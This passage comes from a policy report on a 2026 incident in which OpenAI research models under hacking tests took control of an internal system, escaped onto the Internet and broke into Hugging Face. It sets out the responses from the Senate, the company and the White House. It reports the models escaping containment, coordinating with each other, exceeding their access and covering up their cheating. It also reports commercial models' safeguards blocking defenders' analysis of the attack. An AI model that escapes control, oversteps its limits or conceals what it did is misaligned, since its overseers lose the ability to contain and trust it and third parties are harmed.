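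Marius Hobbhahn, whose organisation had shown the insider-trading demonstration at Bletchley Park, told the senators, "These are our warning shots." The incident met several of the conditions that writers on AI governance had set for a warning shot. It was sudden, it surprised the company responsible, nobody disputed that AI had done it, and proposals were ready. But nobody was injured, there were hardly any pictures, and most people had probably never heard of Hugging Face.

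Hawley argued for liability, on the principle that "if you break it, you pay for it". *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that he wants AI developers to face the standards that apply to other products. His position put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), which described his bill as still to come. Ohm suggested strict liability when AI agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure, meaning that a company would pay for the harm even if it had been careful. That rule would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion.

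Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that nobody knew how many such incidents had happened, because companies may never report them. A mandatory reporting rule is the obvious remedy, provided it covers incidents that occur during tests.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had more warning than its disclosure of 21 July suggested. On 27 June a monitoring tool picked up unusual activity, which staff traced to the hacking tests. On-call staff advised that the tests could continue. On 5 July responders found that the models had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. The responders took the system offline, made repairs and resumed the tests two days later. The models got out onto the Internet the next day.

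Staff fixed the particular fault and carried on, treating these near misses much as the participants in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments treated the lucky space mission. OpenAI conceded in its report that some early signals could have led to a quicker response, and that incident managers had not understood how much the models were communicating with one another.

After 20 July OpenAI acted faster. It blocked the hacking evaluation, cut the test environment's outside connections, and by 25 July had stopped all training and use of the research model. Other AI executives pressed it for an explanation (Fortune, 2026), and it promised a full technical report. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for success. The Jerusalem Post's *Alabama launches probe into OpenAI after agent hacks tech company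 during testing* reports that OpenAI, which was heading towards a stock market listing, had agreed to develop models more slowly while it overhauled its research systems.

Despite the overhaul, a research model gained limited access to the Internet in September, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. This second pause is the best evidence that the July incident changed how the company behaves. When staff found models in control of an internal system on 5 July, a few days before the break-in, they resumed testing within two days. The September breach was less serious, but OpenAI paused this work for 11 days.

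In November, OpenAI described its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains its most advanced models without live Internet access and uses its strongest models to continually test the barriers meant to contain them. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model has to pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The company also writes safety cases, which are common in industries such as nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

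OpenAI has, in effect, built much of the kill switch that Lieu's bill would require. The switch's speed matters less than the new monitoring and reviews, if they work, because in July the company took nine days from the start of the break-in to realise there was anything to stop. But OpenAI set the monitoring and review rules itself and can relax them, perhaps if a competitor pulls ahead.

### The White House accord

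On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the commitments as internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

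The executive order of 2 June gave officials 60 days to create a framework for reviewing new models, so a meeting between the government and the companies was due at the beginning of August whatever happened in July. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) presents the White House meeting on 4 August as following a series of incidents with rogue models, but the Hugging Face intrusion did not start the talks.

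It is harder to tell whether the July intrusion prompted the accord. The June order was mainly meant to let the government see models before their release, which would have done nothing about a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The accord deals with what happens inside the companies, and *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) lists protection against "unintended system access" among its commitments. That phrase fairly describes what OpenAI's models did in July, but such access is also a common worry in computer security, and outside audits were an old proposal already in the FRONTIER Act. The accord was signed nine days after OpenAI's second failure had halted its best models, and that failure may have been just as much on the participants' minds.

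The incident therefore probably shaped part of the accord, but this is an inference from the wording and the dates. That evidence is weaker than the Pentagon's 1999 slides, which compared Eligible Receiver and Solar Sunrise finding by finding.

On 3 December the White House announced deadlines, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The six companies are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will apparently start work a month before the standards are settled. The deadlines put the accord into practice, so they are no stronger evidence of the incident's influence than the accord itself. They are still more than Britain got from the companies at Bletchley Park, because outsiders can easily see whether a company has hired an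 auditor by a given date.

### Reasons for doing less

Several people closely involved thought the incident called for a limited response or a different one. Delangue argued for openness. In a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, he said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret" and called for broad access to AI for every defender. Hugging Face's business depends on openly shared models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it also had a good example to support it. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because the records were full of real attack commands. The staff used an open model from a Chinese company instead. They did not conclude that safeguards are a mistake, but rules that restrict powerful models can hamper the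 victims of an attack as well as the attackers.

At the Senate hearing, the main objection to slowing down was that China might not do the same. Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place" because the United States could then fall behind. Joni Ernst, a Republican from Iowa, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, doubted that the Chinese government, which controls the Internet so tightly, would let rogue AI agents run loose in its own economy.

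Gallego's point is reasonable, but a government could tightly restrict AI agents at home and still race to build more capable ones. Ernst's objection is strong against a pause like the one Sanders proposed, but much weaker against most of the measures under discussion, since a company can report an escape or pay for the damage without falling far behind its rivals.

Others regarded the event as a security failure with an obvious human cause. The DeepLearning.AI article argues that people trained the models to find weaknesses, aimed them at a hacking test and removed safeguards that might have contained them. "Whoever removes known safety measures owns what happens next," it concludes. Testimony at the hearing gives this view some support. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system helped the attacker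 try thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette thought AI was making attacks on industrial systems faster and easier rather than producing new kinds of attack.

OpenAI made ordinary mistakes, including continuing after two alarms. But comparing the incident to an ordinary breach leaves out that the agents tried to cover up their cheating and escaped through previously unknown flaws, which routine security work alone would not have fixed. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) quotes the researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who expects more incidents of this type because he thinks such models are unpredictable and ultimately uncontrollable. One escape is far too little evidence for that claim.

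The disagreement matters less for policy than it might seem, because a person can believe that the models only did what careless people had set them up to do and still support liability, audits and incident reports. If OpenAI "owns" the result, as stated in the DeepLearning.AI article, it should presumably pay for the damage, which is what Hawley wants.

### The April disclosure and the July incident

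Anthropic's April disclosure of what Mythos Preview could do harmed nobody, whereas OpenAI's models broke into a real company. The break-in probably led to more letters, bills and hearings than the disclosure did. But the toughest federal action of the year, the forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models, came after the disclosure and before the break-in, though the disclosure may not have been its main cause.

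Legal authority explains part of the difference. Officials who saw Mythos Preview as a possible weapon could use export controls, but no comparable federal power covers a company that loses control of its own experiment. Attorneys general and private litigants had to rely on consumer protection and computer access laws, and members of Congress who wanted a better law needed enough votes to pass one.

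Acting had also become easier by July, in a way that favoured a mild response. The June order had given the White House a framework and a series of meetings with the companies, so officials could add the new problem to the agenda instead of starting again. OpenAI had stopped the tests and locked away the model before anyone ordered it to. The teenagers behind Solar Sunrise did less damage but had a larger effect on the Pentagon, perhaps because the alarmed officials ran the networks that needed fixing. In 2026 OpenAI was in that position, and it changed more than any government did.

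The comparison is imperfect because the two events happened three months apart and concerned different companies, and because anyone alarmed in July had already heard about Mythos Preview. The times in the table run from April for the disclosure and, for the incident, from 21 July, when OpenAI identified its models.

| | Mythos Preview disclosure | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| First bill or executive order | 2 June: executive order (within two months) | 23 July: AI Kill Switch Act, already drafted (2 days) |
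| First federal policy adopted | 2 June: the same order | 29 September: White House accord, credit uncertain (10 weeks) |
| First legally binding step | 12 June: Commerce Department forces Anthropic to withdraw two models, credit uncertain (about two months) | 24 August: Alabama subpoena (34 days) |
| What that step required | One company to withhold its best models, for 19 days | One company to hand over documents |
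| Highest level of government response | Binding restriction on particular models | Voluntary commitments with deadlines |
| Position in early December | Voluntary framework for testing models before release, details secret | Safety teams and auditors due by 31 December, no new federal law |
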